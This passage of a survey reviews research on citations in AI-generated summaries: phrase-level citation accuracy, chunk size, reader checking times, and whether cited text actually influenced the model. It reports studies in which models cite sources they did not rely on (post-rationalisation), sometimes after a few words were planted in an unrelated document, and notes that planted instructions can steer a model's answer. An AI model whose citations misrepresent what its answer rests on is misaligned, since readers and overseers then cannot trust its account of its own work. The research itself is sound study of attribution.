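The models' F1 scores for citing sentences are close, from 86.2% to 90.9%, but their scores for citing phrases vary more, from 66.1% to 84.5%. GLM-5.1 is the best at citing phrases. About nine in ten of its phrases pass both tests, so it must have copied at least that many correctly. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, GPT-4o mini copied only 11% of its evidence exactly, although the passages were longer and therefore harder to copy.

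Every model has higher phrase precision than recall. Chu and colleagues conclude that models highlight too cautiously, marking a few good phrases and leaving out others. That doesn't seem to fit GPT-5.2, whose valid phrases take up about 47% of the words in their sentences, compared with 30% for GLM-5.1. GPT-5.2 marks more text than GLM-5.1 but matches fewer of the annotators' phrases, perhaps because it marks long stretches where the annotators marked short ones.

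Models find the supporting phrase most easily when the evidence is short and has standard wording. Averaged over the models, phrase F1 is 91.2% for blinding (whether patients and doctors knew who got which treatment) and 88.5% for funding. It is only 70.4% for adverse events, 66.8% for outcomes and 62.2% for the trial's objective. Adverse events and outcomes are among what a doctor would most want to check.

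Larger models do better only up to a point. In the Qwen3 series, phrase F1 rises from 66.1% at 8 billion parameters to 78.6% at 14 billion, then falls to 76.7% at 32 billion. The fall is small but probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 3.1 points. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scores only 0.4 points more than the 14-billion model.

All eleven models used the intrinsic strategy, with a single prompt and three examples, so the table compares models but can't show which strategy finds phrases best. Its scores also can't be compared with the phrase scores in *PCoA*, because the measures changed between the two versions.

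### How well do people agree on phrases?

When two annotators marked phrases in the same 20 abstracts, their agreement was 0.64. This figure isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.1's 84.5%, because it is a token F1, which counts the exact words both annotators marked, while the models' score also counts phrases that are merely similar.

Chu and colleagues think the annotators mostly agreed on the evidence and differed on where a phrase starts and ends. Such differences can lower the figure a lot. If one annotator marks "lenvatinib 20 mg" and the other marks "lenvatinib 20 mg orally once daily", the three-word phrase and the six-word phrase have three words in common, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

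As with the other automatic scores, the ranking of the models by phrase F1 is more reliable than the values themselves. Using a different embedding model raised phrase F1 by 9.2 points on average but changed the ranking only a little.

### Are smaller citations always better?

A smaller citation is quicker to read but may be harder for a model to choose correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters and 585 questions and summarisation requests about long documents. They divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The model always received the whole document and cited chunks as it wrote, so only the chunk size changed.

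Larger chunks also contain more text, so a citation is more likely to include the evidence. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited a similar number of sentences in total. For example, a statement citing eight single sentences could be compared with one citing a chunk of eight. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Sentences cited in total | Citation F1 with the smallest chunks compared | Citation F1 with the best chunk size |
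|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.59 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.69 (4 sentences) |
| 8–15 | 0.37 (1 sentence) | 0.67 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.40 (2 sentences) | 0.68 (4 sentences) |
| 32–63 | 0.50 (4 sentences) | 0.69 (32 sentences) |

Excluding the first row leaves 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. The smallest chunks were never the best, and chunks of four or eight sentences were best in 12. The best size raised F1 by 2% to 97% in relative terms, with a median of 40%. The answers were about as correct as before. Wang and colleagues attribute the smallest chunks' weaker results to the broken links mentioned earlier, as when one sentence names a person and the next describes a relationship.

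Some of the gain over single sentences comes from the scoring, which counts a chunk as correct if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight neighbouring sentences that together support a claim, but only two are relevant. Cited separately, the sentences have a precision of 2/8 and an F1 of 0.4, but cited as one chunk they have an F1 of 1. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, also peaks below the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. That explains why the largest chunks don't always score best, but not how much of the improvement over single sentences is real.

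The matched groups may also contain different kinds of statements. With eight-sentence chunks, a single citation puts a statement in the 8–15 group. With single sentences, the model has to give at least eight citations, which it probably does mainly for difficult claims or when citing carelessly. A second test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the groups. Wang and colleagues used half the questions to pick the best chunk size for each dataset, then applied it to the other half. This raised F1 by 16% to 30% compared with single sentences, though the counting problem remains.

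For trial abstracts, the study is weak evidence against citing sentences. It excludes statements that cite only one sentence, but a summary in *MAPLE* often needs only one. It also provides no direct evidence about phrases, which *MAPLE* cites in addition to sentences. A system for long documents could similarly cite a paragraph for context and highlight the relevant words inside it.

### Letting the reader choose the phrase

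A summary sentence often contains several facts, and a reader may doubt only one. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, let the reader highlight any part of the summary and then search for its source. This is a post-hoc method, but it runs only on request. It has two steps:

1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that makes sense on its own. "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating".
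2. The system finds the source spans that support this statement. If the summary already has citations, it searches only the cited text.

For the second step, prompting a language model worked much better than comparing the model's internal representations of the words. The table shows the prompting results for news summaries with simulated highlights. Support is the share of rewritten statements that an automatic judge found supported, and length excludes common words such as "the".

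| Citations the summary started with | Length before / after | Support before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reader has all the articles) | 1,682 / 32 words | 84.5% / 49.7% |
| Whole articles, cited while writing | 979 / 42 words | 74.8% / 44.3% |
| Short spans, chosen first | 33 / 15 words | 58.0% / 42.4% |

The citations become far shorter, but fewer than half of the statements remain fully supported. The missing part is often context. In one example, the spans support a list of "issues" but not the fact that these issues concern a Supreme Court nominee. When the judge used the facts without the added context, support after the search was higher, at 56% to 72%. In their own small check, Hirsch and colleagues found an even larger loss for summaries without citations, from 91.5% to 39.0%.

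They also used human annotations to estimate how much a reader would need to read if the search worked perfectly. Checking a single fact would take 128 characters of source spans, while checking a whole summary sentence would take 231, so asking about one fact reduces the reading by about 45%. Hirsch and colleagues report a 54% saving, but they compare the 128 characters with the 279 in the full source sentences behind the same fact. Their figure is a fair estimate of how much less people read when shown phrases instead of full sentences, and it falls within the range in *MAPLE*.

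### Do readers benefit?

Guan's checking times for CAMS, mentioned earlier, are the best timing data. Three graduate students each judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They saw each claim with its cited text, but not the system's name, and decided whether the text fully supported the claim. The claims were mixed in a balanced order so that practice couldn't favour one system.

| System | Cited tokens per claim | Mean time per claim | Median time |
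|---|---|---|---|
| Citing passages while writing | 95 | 31 s | 27 s |
| Method of Slobodkin and colleagues | 34 | 14 s | 13 s |
| CAMS | 22 | 9 s | 8 s |

CAMS cut the mean time by a factor of 3.4, but 17 of the 22 seconds saved came from citing spans instead of passages, which the older method also does. Citing phrases saves about 20 words in *MAPLE*, which would be roughly six to ten seconds per summary at the rates in this table. The students also couldn't open the rest of the article, so if a span lacked context, they marked the claim as not fully supported. A doctor would have to look for that context, so the real saving from very short citations may be smaller.

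*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested whether links help people find errors. GPT-4 summarised medical notes, split each summary into claims, and linked each claim to a passage in the note. Hovering over a claim highlighted that passage. Twenty people answered questions about the notes, with links for only half the questions.

When the summary contained an error that mattered to the question, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70% and cut the time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. When experts had verified the summary, the share rose from 75% to 90%, which could have been chance. Readers were about equally confident with and without links, so those without links mostly didn't notice when they were wrong.

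The gain would be smaller in everyday use, because the questions were designed around the errors, and reviewers found fabrications in only 3 of 34 GPT-4 summaries. The study also compared phrase links only with no links, so it doesn't show that they work better than sentence links. In a separate check, only 129 of 159 links were completely correct, and Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader trust a false claim.

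The kind of evidence matters as well as its length. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check AI-generated answers about news articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had a language model's explanation of the answer. People checked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, with similar accuracy. Checking with the explanations was also fast, but people missed more errors. This supports the rule in *MAPLE* that phrases must be copied from the source.

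Even good evidence may not change how people use a model's answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI-generated answer to claims and evidence in scientific papers, and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the model less than when they had ordinary source citations, but they did not edit its text more heavily. Many found the extra detail helpful in principle but said it cluttered the screen, especially when they had little time.

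## Do the citations show what the model relied on?

Despite its name, a "contributory phrase" can pass both of *MAPLE*'s tests without having helped to produce the summary. For example, a model could recall the dose of lenvatinib from its training and then add the phrase that states it. The scores for sentence citations don't measure whether the model used the cited text either.

### Support and use

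Papers use "faithful" in two senses. Guan uses it to mean that the document supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, and call a citation faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the claim.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that names Berlin as the capital. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from training and the model cited the document because it supports that answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text and the same citation in both cases.

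Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, introduced the terms "corroborative" and "contributive" for this difference between support and use. If a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any reliable reference work corroborates the figure, whichever model wrote it. They counted only training documents as contributing evidence, and a document contributed to the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Later work applies the same distinction to the text in the model's input.

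### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, a model trained to cite retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from a cited answer, added it to a document that didn't support the answer, and asked the question again. For example, after the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked again, the model cited that text too.

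| Where they added the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Share of these citing the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant document the model hadn't cited | 476 | 57% |
| Document cited for another statement | 525 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited its two original documents, and it may have used them. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough to make the model cite a document.

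In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original. When they added four words to an uncited passage, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Part of the difference from Wallat and colleagues' 57% arises because they left out answers that no longer contained the phrase. Including those answers would lower their figure to 39%.

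Even the lower rates may overstate the problem. In one case, the model cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon about the Joker, and the model cited that summary instead. But the altered summary almost states the answer, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages, so the model may have relied on it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection but haven't checked how often it applies.

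They also tested three models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None moved its citations measurably less often than the original, which makes sense because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

### Changing the facts in the source

A more direct test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a year, in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false number must have come from the passages, while one with the original number probably came from training.

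Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1% to 16% of the answers that could be classified came from training. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still had a citation, even though the number in the cited passage had been changed. The share of answers that came from training depends on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the year was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by more than a century.

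A model usually used the passage even when it had learned the fact in training. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. That is reassuring for summaries of well-known trials, though the test used questions rather than summaries.

An entailment model did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the cited passage from answers given from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their test the cited passage contradicted the answer from memory, so a good entailment model should have detected the contradiction. The result therefore also shows that such models handle changed numbers poorly.

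### Removing sentences

One way to measure how much a source sentence contributed to a statement is to remove the sentence and see how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. *SelfCite* also uses this method. The numbers below are an invented example for the statement that patients took 20 mg of lenvatinib once a day.

| Sentence removed from the abstract | Probability of the statement | Drop in log-probability |
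|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| 1 (aim of the trial) | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 2 (doses of both drugs) | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| 3 (dose of docetaxel) | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The drop for sentence 2 is ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.77, so this sentence contributed far more than the others.

Removing one sentence at a time fails when the source repeats itself. If another sentence also gave the dose, the model could use either one, and removing just one would change almost nothing. It also takes a separate run for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random sets of sentences, about half the text each time, and fit the formula

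ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributes. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, and 32 runs are therefore enough for one text of 98 sentences.

Suppose two sentences give the dose, and *p* is 0.80 if at least one is present and 0.05 if both are missing. Both are missing in about a quarter of the runs, so their effect shows up in the fit. Without the adjustment that favours zeros, the fit would give each sentence a weight of about 2.2.

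*ContextCite* can also help explain errors. If a summary wrongly states that patients received lenvatinib intravenously, a search for support should find nothing, but *ContextCite* would probably point to sentence 2, where "intravenously" describes the other drug. *ContextCite* can also expose hidden instructions in a source. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions that changed a model's answer, the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

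However, a sentence's contribution doesn't show where a fact came from. When Abbas and colleagues used *ContextCite* to tell whether answers came from memory or from the passages, it did no better than chance. They suggest that a model can often produce the same answer from memory or from another passage, so removing one passage has little effect whichever source the model used.

### Reading the model's attention

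Running a model dozens of times for each statement takes a lot of computation, so other methods use the model's attention weights, which it computes anyway. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the average over all heads worked almost as well as *ContextCite* for Llama 3 8B but poorly for another small model, Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns to combine the heads to predict the effect of removing text. Its results are comparable to those of much slower methods.

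*Reading Citations from Attention* (2026) takes citations from a single attention head. The method matches generated clauses to source sentences by comparing their embeddings, then picks the head that most reliably focuses on the matching sentence. The model then writes an answer without being asked for citations. For each clause, a program adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and cites the sentences that received the most, or none if the attention is spread widely.

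The table gives citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, first as an average over all its datasets and then for the summaries of government reports.

| Model | Citing while writing | Matching by embeddings afterwards | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 / 15.1 | 65.8 / 80.0 | 82.7 / 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 / 62.0 | 67.5 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 / 16.8 | 68.0 / 83.9 | 83.5 / 86.7 |
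| LongCite-8B | 72.0 / 78.5 | Not tested | 86.4 / 91.1 |

Attention gives the best citations for every model, though for summaries it beats matching by only three to nine points. The models didn't have to cite, so their answers were the same as without citations, except for LongCite-8B, which still wrote in its citation format.

These scores measure only whether the cited sentences support the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The method chooses the attention head by similarity in meaning, and nobody removed the cited sentences to see whether the answer changed. The method can also miss the most important evidence. In one published example, the question was when an ice hockey arena was completed, and the answer was 1998. The sentence cited from attention confirms that a match took place there but doesn't give the year.

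In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested both whether the cited text supported what the model wrote and whether the model relied on it. Their method finds the source words that get the most attention for each word of a phrase, then adds the evidence for grammatically related words, such as the subject and verb. On two sets of questions, it picked the same passage as human annotators in 78% to 94% of cases.

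The causal test measured the drop in log-probability when the passage was removed. For answers written by Qwen2 7B on one of the sets, the average drop was 6.17, compared with 0.81 for a random passage and 6.41 for the most influential one. The method therefore usually found a passage that influenced the model. But attention from a different model, Llama 2, worked just as well (6.18), so the method doesn't depend on the internal workings of the model that wrote the answer. The answers mostly copied words from the source, so the same passage probably both supports and causes them. In a summary that paraphrases several sentences, the passage that supports a claim and the passage that caused it could differ more often.

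### What this means for the three strategies

Choosing evidence first gives the strongest assurance that the model relied on the text it cites, provided the writing step receives only the selected sentences. The rest of the document then can't directly affect the wording, but the model can still add facts from its training or ignore some of the selected sentences. The assurance is weaker if the model can still see the rest of the document, as in the system of Slobodkin and colleagues. CAMS guarantees that every citation leads to real source text, but not that the model used that text.

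With the intrinsic strategy, the model may not have relied on the sentences it cites, even if it lists their numbers before it writes the summary.

Wallat and colleagues call post-hoc citations unfaithful by design, but it seems fairer to say that these citations aren't meant to show what the model used. If only one sentence in an abstract gives the dose, a search for support will probably return the sentence the model used, but it doesn't test whether the model used it. A method that runs after the text is finished can still measure the source's effect on the model, as *ContextCite* does.

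### When does use matter?

A doctor who checks a dose against a trial report only needs the cited sentence to support the summary. If that sentence gives the same dose, the summary matches the report on the dose, even if the model remembered it from training. In a user study, *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* found that supporting sentences helped people check answers faster and more accurately.

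Knowing which text the model used matters when someone wants to explain or predict what the model does. A developer fixing an error needs to find the sentence the model misread, and a security team needs to find the text that manipulated the output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who may need both the laws that support a generated document and the training documents from which the model borrowed.

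Knowing whether a model relied on the cited text also helps in judging whether it will work on new documents. The trial abstracts in *PCoA* and *MAPLE* are public, so models may have learned some of them in training. A model that partly relies on memory could score well on these abstracts and do worse on an unpublished trial. Changing a few doses in the test abstracts would show whether the summaries follow the source.

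Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from its own memory, it should list that memory as a source. This would help readers, but nobody can yet enforce it reliably. When Abbas and colleagues tried to automatically flag answers that came from memory, more than half of the flags were wrong even at the best setting.
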